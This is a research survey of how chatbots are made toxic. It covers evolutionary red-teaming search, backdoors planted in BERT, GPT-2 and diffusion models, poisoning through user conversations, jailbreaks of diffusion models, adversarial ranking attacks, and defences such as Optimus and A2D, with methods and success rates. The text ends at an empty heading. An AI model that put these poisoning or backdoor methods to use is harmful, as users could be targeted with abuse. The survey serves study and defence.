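Populations tend to fill up with variations on one successful prompt. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) extends ToxSearch to prevent this by sorting prompts into families, which the paper calls species. Prompts in a family have similar meanings and draw replies with similar scores. Each family keeps at most 25 members, and the search stops using a family that hasn't improved for seven generations. A new kind of prompt can therefore stay in the search for a while even if its first versions score lower than the leading family.

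With families, the highest toxicity score rose from about 0.47 to 0.73. The median of the ten best prompts rose from 0.45 to 0.66, so the increase wasn't due to a single outlier. The prompts also covered more subjects. But only the highest scores rose, and 95% of the prompts scored below about 0.3 with either method.

The size of the gain is uncertain, because Shelar and Desell ran each version only five times. In its ten earlier runs, the original ToxSearch had found a prompt with a score of 0.60, well above the 0.47 it reached here. Both versions ran for 50 generations but may not have made the same number of queries. Perspective both guided the search and graded the results, so some of the highest scores may reflect its errors.

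A later study, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), compared four ways of forming families with a search that had none. It fixed the number of queries at 2,000 and ran each version ten times. The typical average score of the 50 best prompts was 0.60 without families and between 0.63 and 0.80 with them. These scores come from OpenAI's moderation service and measure how far a reply helps with illegal activity, so they can't confirm the increase in toxicity, but they make it more likely that families help this kind of search in general.

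It is less clear why they help. One of the two versions that reached 0.80 typically had 55 families. The other had only two, and nearly all its sorted prompts were in one of them. The best prompts became more alike over time in every version. In the version with two families, many of the highest-scoring prompts were rewordings of a few starting questions, including one about attacking databases. Anyone testing a chatbot with such a search should therefore check whether a long list of successful prompts exposes many weaknesses or the same one many times.

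## Can toxic replies be planted during training and set off later?

Researchers have planted toxic replies in GPT-2 and in small chatbots, and a chosen phrase later triggered those replies most of the time. They have also planted backdoors in BERT, but in those attacks the phrase only changed the model's label or answer.

The triggers in the earlier sections exploit what a model has learned from ordinary text, so an attacker has to search for one that works. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the phrase in advance and trains the model to respond to it. Nearly any phrase will do, but the attacker has to supply the model's weights or some of its training data.

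*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, a short phrase precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, the model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it still gets about 88% of its answers right, so the owner would have to guess the phrase to notice anything.

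The trigger can also be a style or a topic. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes a backdoor that responds to youth slang, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to any question about a chosen topic. In *Spinning Language Models* (2021), a chosen name changes the tone of otherwise accurate text, and the tones tested include toxicity. Customers could easily set off triggers like these by accident.

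### Backdoors in BERT and GPT-2

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who alters a pretrained model and publishes it for companies to download. The attacker doesn't know how a company will adapt the model or how much of it the company will retrain.

Their triggers were single words or pairs of ordinary words. Requiring both words of a pair makes accidental triggering rarer, but GPT-2 didn't learn this rule from poisoned examples alone, and gave toxic replies to 55% to 66% of prompts that contained only one of the words. The team then added training examples that paired just one of the words with a harmless continuation, which cut this to between 4% and 9%.

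Words inserted into a text at random look odd, so Zhang and colleagues put them inside natural sentences. They trained a version of GPT-2 on two million pairs of neighbouring sentences to write a sentence that contains given words and fits the text beside it. Given two first names and a line about a popular TV series, it wrote that one person's boyfriend would suit the series. Crowd workers rated the fluency of its sentences at 3.84 out of 5, about the same as real ones (3.77).

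To plant the backdoor, they changed the model's weights in proportion to

−(gradient on clean examples + 4 × gradient on poisoned examples)

The team trained a temporary output layer on the clean examples only, to imitate how a company would later adapt the model. This forces the backdoor into the part of the model that the attacker publishes. The table gives the success rates after the team adapted each model on clean data. XLNet is a 2019 alternative to BERT.

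| Model | Task | Effect of the trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Label comments as toxic or not | Wrong label | 92–99% |
| XLNet | Label comments as toxic or not | Wrong label | 86–97% |
| BERT | Find an answer in a passage | Answer comes from the attacker's sentence | 83–93% |
| XLNet | Find an answer in a passage | Answer comes from the attacker's sentence | 79–97% |
| GPT-2, most weights left alone | Continue a text | Toxic continuation | 94–97% |
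| GPT-2, all weights retrained | Continue a text | Toxic continuation | 74–80% |

In the labelling task, BERT only mislabelled comments that people had written. The passage task is closer to toxic output, because the phrase BERT copied from the attacker's sentence could have been an insult. But Zhang and colleagues didn't try insults. The attacker would also need to get the sentence into a document that the system reads.

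GPT-2 was the only model that wrote toxic text. The researchers poisoned 2.5% of its training passages by inserting a trigger sentence and, one to three sentences later, an insult taken from online comments. In one example, GPT-2 responded to a prompt about solar eclipses with an insult, then continued writing about eclipses. On clean prompts, 3% to 4% of the continuations were toxic when the researchers kept most weights fixed, and about 0.5% were toxic when they retrained all of them. Retraining the whole model weakened the backdoor but was far from removing it.

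The same classifier selected the insults for training and scored the results, which could have inflated the success rates. But people who read a sample of 40 continuations largely agreed with the classifier. They rated the ones it had labeled toxic as toxic 93% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

An attacker who can't supply the model's weights can still plant an effective trigger by supplying training data. The team started with a clean GPT-2 and poisoned 2.5% of the company's training texts. The trigger then produced toxic continuations 82% to 89% of the time when most weights were frozen during training, and 60% to 73% of the time when all of them were retrained.

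Could a backdoor make BERT fill a blank with an insult? There seems to be no published test, but masked diffusion models, which also learn by restoring hidden words, offer a close comparison. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, changed how training hides words in the poisoned examples. If a token normally stays visible with probability α, then in these examples it becomes

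- the trigger with probability (1 − α) × ρ
- the usual mask with probability (1 − α) × (1 − ρ)

where ρ sets how often the trigger takes the mask's place. The model then learns to turn the trigger into the attacker's text just as it turns masks into ordinary words. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger produced the chosen text almost every time in a small model trained from scratch. The texts were fixed strings, such as a command that deletes a user's files, and none was an insult.

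This attacker controls the training itself. When Cao and colleagues only added poisoned examples to normal training, the attack was much weaker, and it worked less than 2% of the time when the target was one token long. So an attacker who retrains BERT and publishes the result could probably make it insert insults, but one who can only add texts to its training data might fail.

### Teaching a chatbot through its users

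Some companies periodically retrain a chatbot on its recent conversations. They use the users' messages as examples of good replies, because training on the chatbot's own replies would reinforce its mistakes. Anyone who insults such a chatbot therefore teaches it to insult others, as happened with Microsoft's Tay.

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) automated the attack in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. They targeted the small distilled BlenderBot and a chatbot they built on BART, a model that reads the whole message in both directions, as BERT does, but writes its reply from left to right. They generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each target, with other chatbots playing the ordinary users.

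The attacker took part in between 1% and 40% of the conversations. In the untargeted attack, the attacker sent only insults, written by a chatbot that the team had trained on toxic Reddit comments. In the backdoor attack, the attacker sent a harmless message containing a trigger word, waited for the reply and then sent an insult. The targeted chatbot later learned from this exchange to respond with an insult when the trigger appears earlier in the conversation.

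The table gives the share of harmless messages that drew a toxic reply after retraining. In the backdoor columns, these messages contain the trigger.

| Conversations poisoned | BART, untargeted | BlenderBot, untargeted | BART, backdoor | BlenderBot, backdoor | BlenderBot, backdoor with repetitive insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 74.8% | 6.5% | 70.6% |
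| 30% | 22.0% | 7.6% | 89.6% | 2.2% | 99.5% |

The untargeted attack has to poison many conversations before users who send harmless messages notice toxic replies, though users who send toxic messages notice sooner. With 1% of conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot already gave toxic replies to 10% of toxic messages. The backdoor attack is more efficient. With 10% of conversations poisoned, the trigger drew a toxic reply from BART three times out of four, while only 1.3% of harmless messages without the trigger did.

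BlenderBot resisted better, perhaps because its developers had trained it on friendly and empathetic conversations. That protection failed when the attacker's insults were similar to one another, but a company could spot repetitive insults more easily. The true rates are probably higher than those in the table, because the BERT classifier that graded the replies misses about a third of toxic texts.

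Poisoning 10% of the conversations may be hard. If a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, the attacker needs to poison 10,000 of them, and Weeks and colleagues didn't test whether a company would notice the fake accounts. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that the attack isn't stealthy, since anyone can see that a chatbot has become toxic. This objection is weaker for the backdoor, which doesn't produce toxic replies until someone uses the trigger.

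Removing toxic messages before retraining nearly eliminated toxic replies to harmless messages, with or without the trigger. The researchers then had the attacker replace words with synonyms until a substitute classifier no longer recognised the insults. With these disguised insults, the backdoor worked 47% of the time on the BART chatbot despite the filter, and 13% of the time when the filter also checked the chatbot's replies.

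### What each attack requires and whom it harms

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who receives the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a trigger in an untouched chatbot | A chat window, or the weights of a similar model | Usually the attacker |
| Publishing a backdoored model | A company that downloads it | Anyone whose text contains the trigger |
| Poisoning training texts | A company that trains on them | Anyone whose text contains the trigger |
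| Untargeted toxic conversations | A chatbot that learns from its users, and many conversations | Any user, especially rude ones |
| Backdoor through conversations | A chatbot that learns from its users, and fewer conversations | Users who mention the trigger |

The harm a backdoor does depends on its trigger. If the trigger is a rare phrase, only the attacker is likely to use it, and the main harm is to the company's reputation. But Weeks and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose a word that people use when they discuss a minority group or a political belief, so that the chatbot abuses those users in particular. In a group chat, the attacker can also type the trigger to expose everyone else to the toxic reply.

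A company can prevent attacks made through conversations by not training on those conversations. A backdoor in a downloaded model is harder to rule out, because the model behaves normally in tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the trigger words from backdoored BERT classifiers with an existing method, which searches for words that push every input towards one label. When the attacker had put the trigger words in natural sentences, the method's 20 best guesses included a trigger word in 25% to 44% of cases, compared with 75% to 88% when the attacker had inserted the words at random.

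### Replacing toxic replies before training

Several of the researchers behind the conversation attack later developed a defence for companies that have to train on data they can't trust. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) first use a classifier to flag toxic replies in the training data. Their own classifier is a Llama 2 chat model that is asked whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. They then replace the flagged replies with harmless ones, which they call healing data, rather than deleting them. The replacements are either one fixed polite sentence or kind replies that a language model generates to fit the conversation.

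They then train the chatbot to prefer each harmless reply h to the toxic reply t it replaced, by maximising

log σ(β × [log(p(h) / p₀(h)) − log(p(t) / p₀(t))])

Here p is the probability that the chatbot now gives a reply, p₀ is that probability before this step, β sets how far the chatbot may change, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and σ gives 0.5. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the harmless reply and halving that of the toxic reply raises σ to 0.8.

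In the main test, 30% of the training examples were toxic. The table gives the share of toxic messages that got a toxic reply in tests with the Llama classifier and replies written to fit the conversation. Cheruvu and colleagues needed the preference training only for Llama 2.

| Training | BlenderBot | BART | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% |
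| Flagged replies deleted | 6.5% | 12.6% | 28.2% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 0% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced, plus preference training | – | – | 1.2% |

Replacing the replies works better than deleting them, presumably because the chatbot gets many examples of calm answers to insults. Some toxic replies may remain despite the zeros, since the classifier that graded the replies misses about 40% of toxic ones.

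The team also repeated the conversation attacks by Weeks and colleagues on the BART chatbot, with insults disguised to get past filters. The backdoor succeeded 62% of the time without a defence, 16% with filters applied before training and to the replies, and 0.04% with *Optimus*. The full method roughly doubled the training time in one test with Llama 2.

The paper's claim that the method is robust even when the classifier misses 85% of one kind of toxicity held for two of the three kinds tested. When the missed kind was replies that agree with a toxic statement, the most common kind in that test, 46% of the chatbot's replies were still toxic, compared with 13% after training on clean data. *Optimus* also assumes that the original model is trustworthy, so it isn't designed to remove a backdoor already present in a downloaded model.

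### How much poison is enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean text the training data contained. If toxic conversations work the same way, a chatbot with millions of users would be no harder to poison than a small one. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that depends only on the share of poisoned examples, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In that case, an attacker would need more conversations as the chatbot became more popular. The results by Weeks and colleagues can't show which pattern toxic conversations follow, because they varied the share of poisoned data but kept the total amount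 the same.

It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that the larger ones learn harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison planted in web content and finds that later training in following instructions erases more of the poison's effect in larger models. Both findings can be true, because poison from the web has to survive all the training that follows, while poison in a company's own conversations is introduced at the end of training.

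Adding clean data to a poisoned training set doesn't always weaken the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A fresh copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned the name, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

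They explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so training can link German to either one, and it tends to choose the task because that is the stronger signal. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 very similar clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and leaves L at 0.03.

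Nobody has tested whether toxic replies can be planted during training and set off later. The closest experiment used training examples of cheating on tasks, each paired with an instruction that encouraged cheating. When the model was given that instruction after training, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned if it had trained only on the poisoned examples, and 15.7% if 80% of the examples were clean. The increase was modest, and both language models in the study were small.

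If the effect extends to insults, a chatbot that learns from its users would be especially vulnerable, because ordinary customers supply thousands of similar conversations without the trigger. A company might train a test model on a suspicious batch of conversations alone and see nothing wrong, but mixing that batch with the rest could then activate the backdoor. Training the test model on the full mixture avoids this mistake, but its replies will still look normal unless the testers happen to use the trigger.

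## Do newer models that write by filling in blanks have the same weakness?

Masked diffusion models are large relatives of BERT that can write whole replies, and researchers have made safety-trained ones produce harmful text. But nearly all of this evidence is about harmful compliance, where a model helps with a dangerous request. A few studies measured toxic output, mostly in small models. The newer models can probably be made abusive too, but nobody seems to have measured how easily.

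### From one blank to a whole reply

BERT's training always selects 15% of the tokens for prediction. In a masked diffusion model, the share varies. For each text, training draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t, so the network sometimes has to restore a single word and sometimes nearly everything. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model called LLaDA this way, by minimising

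average over texts and t of (1/t) × Σ −log p(true token | partly hidden text), where the sum runs over the hidden tokens

Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that the sum is BERT's masked-word loss. Dividing it by t corrects for the number of hidden tokens by scaling the loss to the full text. If t is 0.2 in a text of ten tokens, about two are hidden, and if the model gives each true token a probability of 0.5, the sum is 1.4 and the corrected loss is 6.9. If t is 0.8, about eight are hidden. With so little context, the model might give each true token a probability of only 0.25, for a sum of 11.1 and a corrected loss of 13.9.

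Varying the share of blanks also solves a problem with BERT, whose predictions for different blanks may not fit any single distribution over sentences. A masked diffusion model defines such a distribution through its writing procedure, and Nie and colleagues note that the training loss is an upper bound on the average −log p of real texts under that distribution.

To write a reply, the model starts with a mask in every position. It predicts all the tokens at once, keeps some and masks the rest again. For an eight-token reply in four steps, it would keep two tokens per step. LLaDA usually keeps the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence, so it may settle the last word before the first.

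In the basic procedure, the model can't change a token once it has kept it, so if it keeps an insult, it has to fit the rest of the reply around it. When Wang and Cho resampled BERT's sentences, an insult could disappear in a later round. Kuleshov and colleagues describe newer versions of the procedure that can hide a finished token again and rewrite it.

Even the original BERT can write by filling in blanks, though badly. In *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, Amador Díaz López (2026) found that BERT restored 61% of hidden tokens when 15% were hidden, but only 24% when 60% were. It answered 11% of school science questions correctly, and most of its answers matched none of the options. Further training raised this to 28%, hardly better than guessing among four options, while the larger RoBERTa reached 44%. *dLLM* (2026) describes turning ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style model, into a chatbot by training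 it further on instructions and replies, without changing its architecture.

### LLaDA, Dream and their successors

The first large LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. Nie and colleagues trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.5 million pairs of instructions and replies, but didn't use reinforcement learning to align it. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model also from 2025, started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model.

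Both families of model have grown quickly since. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group and several universities scaled LLaDA up to 100 billion parameters. In July 2026, Ant released LLaDA2.2, which can correct its own text while it carries out tasks as an agent, according to 第一财经's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026). Google's experimental DiffusionGemma has 25 billion parameters and writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one graphics processor, Thakoor (2026) reports in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. It is closely related to masked diffusion models but isn't one, because it starts from random tokens instead of masks.

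These models are attractive mainly because they are fast, since they can fill in many tokens per step. Kuleshov and colleagues also list a commercial model, Mercury, and open models from NVIDIA, but note that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model on the scale of the strongest autoregressive ones. The safety studies below used the original LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5, and Dream, so their numbers may not hold for the 2026 models.

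### Why safety training may not carry over

A refusal from an autoregressive model usually depends on its first few words. Once the model has written that it can't help, the rest follows naturally. A masked diffusion model has no fixed starting point, and it fits each token to the text on both sides. If the surrounding text sounds like a helpful answer to a dangerous request, a refusal in the middle fits badly. BERT has the same tendency on a smaller scale.

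Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured how long the effect of LLaDA's later training lasts within a reply. They followed harmful answers to 150 requests and compared the trained model's probabilities at each step with those of the base model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p_trained(w) × log(p_trained(w) / p_base(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary

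Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that continues the harmful answer. The divergence is 1.76 if training raises the probability of the refusal token from 10% to 90%, but only 0.002 if it raises it to 12%. In LLaDA, the divergence was high in the first steps and then fell quickly, whether the model filled the blanks from left to right, at random or in order of confidence.

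Autoregressive models show similar fading, and the team didn't measure one for comparison, so this experiment doesn't show that diffusion models are worse. The team also found that ordinary refusal training reduced LLaDA's harmful replies to plain requests from 14.6% to 5.0%, but only lowered the success rate of an attack designed for diffusion models from 82.9% to 79.6%.

### Training for safe output in any order

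Jeung and colleagues trained the model on harmful answers with random tokens hidden, as in normal training, but made the correct prediction for every hidden position the end-of-text marker instead of the original token. They also trained it on safe answers in the usual way, so that it wouldn't learn to end every reply. Because the number and positions of the hidden tokens vary, the model learns to stop wherever harmful content appears and however much of the reply it has already written.

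The team trained each model on 30,000 examples and tested it with plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The table gives the average success rate.

| Model | Before | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

With A2D, the attack designed for diffusion models succeeded between 0% and 3.5% of the time. Attacks that reword the request worked better, and one still succeeded 22.5% of the time when LLaDA wrote from left to right.

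Both models lost little ability. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general tests and from 41.4 to 40.6 in mathematics and science, but rose from 32.6 to 35.0 in programming. Dream lost 0.8 points on general tests and 1.3 in mathematics and science.

The effect on harmless requests is less clear. None of the models refused any of a standard set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. On 70 longer requests of this kind, LLaDA answered 55.7% before the training and 47.1% after, a difference of only six requests. LLaDA-1.5 answered six more after the training. Dream answered only about one in seven with or without A2D.

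The probability of the end marker can also be used to detect harm. If the model stops whenever this probability is above 0.9 for the first word of the reply, it rejects harmful requests six times faster and wrongly refuses 1.6% of harmless questions. When the harm appears later, the reply breaks off partway, so a company would probably want to replace the cut-off reply with a polite message.

### Steering the reply and hiding tokens again

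Retraining isn't always practical, and a defence can also act while the model writes. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, adjust the model's internal state, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They found one direction in these numbers that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another that separates refusals from harmful answers. At every step, the first direction gives a risk score s, which sets how hard to push the remaining blanks towards a refusal:

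strength = (s − τ) / δ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

LLaDA's threshold τ is 7. If δ were 2, a score of 6 would cause no push, 8 a half-strength push, and 9 or more a full-strength push. Harmless replies should therefore mostly stay as they are.

Steering affects only blanks and can't remove a harmful word that the model has already kept. So after the first 32 tokens, a small classifier checks the model's internal state. If it detects a risk, the method hides all 32 tokens, along with 80% of the user's message, and the model fills in everything again under steering.

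The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, averaged over two language models acting as judges.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA with defence | Dream | Dream with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreak text added to the request | 32.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Persuasive rewording | 6.2% | 4.2% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| Attack designed for diffusion models | 85.5% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 36.0% |
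| Average | 41.4% | 22.7% | 18.5% | 17.3% |

On two other sets of requests, LLaDA's average fell from 50.4% to 24.9% and from 47.5% to 25.6%. The defence stops the standard jailbreak almost completely, but the attack designed for diffusion models still succeeds on LLaDA most of the time. A written reminder to behave responsibly worked slightly better on Dream, with an average of 15.8%, but it raised LLaDA's average to 50.7%.

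Dream's numbers are also unreliable because the two judges disagreed. For the diffusion attack without a defence, one judge counted 64.3% of replies as harmful and the other 7.3%. With the defence, the first judge's figure fell to 60.7% and the second's rose to 11.3%.

Most of the protection against the diffusion attack seems to come from hiding the user's message. The attack succeeded on LLaDA 82.0% of the time without that step and 73.5% without the steering, compared with 85.5% with no defense. But when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, the model rewrites most of it and answers the new version. The test for excessive refusals wouldn't reveal this, because its judge counts any attempt to answer as compliance, even an irrelevant one.

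Lee and colleagues report that the method needs 19.5% more computation. Checking every block of 32 tokens instead of only the first raised this to 39.4% and lowered the diffusion attack's success rate, as scored by one judge, from 59.3% to 52.6%. Scores on harder mathematics and factual questions hardly changed, but LLaDA got worse at school-level word problems. Dream refused 24% of innocent questions, down from 33%.

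An earlier defence, DiffuGuard, hides and rewrites tokens with more randomness. It lowered LLaDA's average from 41.4% to 33.5%, but on Dream about nine in ten replies were broken, for example empty or full of repeated words. A defence that rewrites text therefore needs a readability check on each model.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, steer the word probabilities themselves, away from a collection of known unsafe texts. At each step, the new probability of a token is

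p + β × (p − u)

where p is the model's probability, u is the probability suggested by the unsafe texts that resemble the current draft, and β grows with the resemblance. Suppose the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.3 and "kind" 0.7, while the unsafe texts suggest 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.2, "stupid" falls to 0.2 and "kind" rises to 0.8. About 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts were enough for nearly the full benefit, and a company could fill the collection with insults. The underlying theory guarantees safe output, but only with quantities that the team has to approximate.

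### Studies that measured toxicity itself

The attack success rates for A2D and for steering with re-masking measure harmful compliance, so they don't show how often LLaDA or Dream would insult a customer. Corbo and colleagues found that the two rates can differ widely with jailbreaks. Yusuf and colleagues note that most existing toxicity benchmarks have been used only on autoregressive models.

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, without steering, about 0.3% of texts from MDLM, a small masked diffusion model, were toxic, as were about 1% of those from SSD-LM, a small text diffusion model of a different kind. The researchers then steered SSD-LM towards toxicity by developing eight drafts at once and favouring the ones that scored as more toxic. An independent classifier labelled 29.7% of the results toxic. Steering can thus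 make a model abusive as well as safe, but it requires control over how the model generates text, which a customer in a chat window doesn't have.

*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a method for steering text away from toxicity. It uses a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data to keep 100-token texts below a chosen toxicity threshold, and it was the only method in the comparison that never exceeded the threshold. However, it does not prevent abuse that the classifier misses.

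Writing several tokens at once creates another problem because the model predicts each blank separately. Two words that are harmless alone can form an insult together, and a penalty on single words won't prevent this. In *Grab a Coffee*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) add a second, simpler model that estimates which words are likely to occur together, and a component that tracks partly completed phrases. Their method can lower the probability of a phrase before either word is in place, without retraining the diffusion model.

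## What can go wrong when the target is a company's chatbot?

A toxic reply from a company's chatbot can hurt the customer who reads it, demean people who aren't in the conversation, and embarrass the company. The risk depends mainly on whether the chatbot writes its own replies. A chatbot that picks from staff-approved replies can send the wrong one, but it can't make up an insult.

### Where toxic text can enter

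In the simplest customer chatbots, a BERT-style model works only as a classifier. A customer types "Where is my parcel?", the model returns the label "track a delivery", and a program sends the reply that staff wrote for that label. Other chatbots use the model to rank existing replies and send the best match. A third type uses a generator, usually an autoregressive model, to write each reply from the company's instructions, the conversation and any documents the system has looked up.

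| Design | Job of the BERT-style model | Author of the reply | How toxic text can reach a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies requests | Chooses a label | Staff | Someone wrote it into a script |
| Ranks stored replies | Picks the best match | Staff, or people in old conversations | It is already in the store |
| Writes freely | Finds documents or checks replies | The generator | The generator produces it |

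Many real systems mix these designs. Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, runs on a large language model. In early 2026, it told shoppers about its "mother". According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), these remarks seem to have been scripts from years earlier, which Olive sent when a shopper typed something that looked like a date of birth. The scripts were harmless, but a company that adds a generator to an old chatbot should also check the chatbot's existing scripts.

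A reply that a company has approved can still be offensive if its chatbot sends it in the wrong context. An older chatbot at the bank Virgin Money scolded a customer for using the bank's own name, as if it were an insult. Fortune (2025) reports that this chatbot used basic language processing, unlike the bank's newer one. It had probably sent a polite customer a reprimand that staff wrote for abusive ones.

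Approved replies with blanks to fill in are another exception. If a program copies a customer's name into "Thank you, ___", the customer can enter an insult as their name, though usually only that customer will see it.

### Fooling a model that ranks replies

A chatbot that chooses from stored replies scores each one against the customer's message and sends the reply with the highest score. In one common design, BERT turns the message and each reply into a list of numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. In a simplified example with two numbers per list, "Where is my parcel?" might become (2, 1).

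| Reply | Numbers | Score for (2, 1) | Score for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your parcel is on its way | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Our shop opens at nine | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Text that an attacker has added to the store | (3, 3) | 9 | 3 |

Without the attacker's text, the chatbot sends the reply about the parcel. An attacker might find odd words that change the message's numbers to (0, 1), which would make the chatbot send the opening hours instead. But the chatbot can only send replies from R, so if R contains no insults, no message can make it send one. An attacker who can add text to the store is more dangerous, because the chatbot can then select the added text as its reply to both messages.

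Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, tested the kind of attack used against the store. They took 1,000 conversations in which a model had to pick the next line from 20 candidates, and for each one they wrote an irrelevant line that the model would rank first. To keep the line irrelevant, they excluded the conversation's main words and at least 500 others that the model scored as most similar to the conversation.

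Like the Gumbel softmax method of Wichers and colleagues, their search begins with a weighted mixture of all words in each position. A word with the adjustable score z has the weight

softmax(z / τ)

If two words score 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 when τ is 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 when τ is 0.25. A small τ therefore keeps the mixture close to a single word. A beam search then chooses a real word for each position, and the process repeats until the line's ranking score stops rising.

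The result is usually gibberish. For more fluent lines, Song and colleagues maximised

(1 − β) × S(x, r) + β × log P(r)

where P(r) is the probability that a language model gives the line and β sets how much fluency counts. The table shows how often the crafted line came first in two ranking models. The first compares one list of numbers for the whole conversation with one for the reply, and the second also weighs the conversation's individual tokens. The last column shows the share of genuine replies that a company would lose with a perplexity filter strict enough to catch 90% of the crafted lines.

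| Crafted line | First in the simpler model | First in the other model | Genuine replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps based on *HotFlip* | 78.5% | 73.1% | 1.5% |
| Gibberish from the new search | 99.8% | 99.4% | 5.2% |
| Gibberish adjusted to pass the filter | 92.9% | 90.7% | 76.5% |
| Fluent | 86.0% | 86.6% | 93.8% |

In the simpler model, the gibberish scored 23.8 on average, compared with 17.1 for the correct reply. A perplexity filter works well against plain gibberish but is useless against the fluent lines, which are only loosely fluent. One of them is a string of ordinary words about animals and soldiers that doesn't form a sensible sentence.

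An attacker needs the model's weights, or at least a good substitute. Gibberish and fluent lines made to attack one ranking model also ranked first in a second model 68% to 77% of the time, but both models had started from the same pretrained transformer. In a separate test on recognising paraphrases, texts made to attack BERT never fooled RoBERTa. So an attacker would probably need to know which public model the company started from.

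The attacker also needs a way to add a line to the store of replies. If staff write every reply, only an insider can do this. If the company collects replies from old chats or a public forum, a customer may be able to do it too. Song and colleagues showed that a crafted line can carry advertising. They didn't test insults, but an insult needs only a few words, so it would probably fit as well.

The same weakness could affect chatbots that compose their own replies, because many use a BERT-style model to find documents for the generator. Song and colleagues added crafted sentences to news articles that a BERT-based search system had ranked between 900th and 1,000th for a query. Gibberish sentences moved half of the articles into the top ten, and fluent sentences moved 12%. An attacker who can edit a help page or post a product review might use this method to get an insult into the documents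 passed to the generator. The experiment tested only the ranking, so it doesn't show how often a generator would repeat the insult to a customer.

### What caused the public incidents

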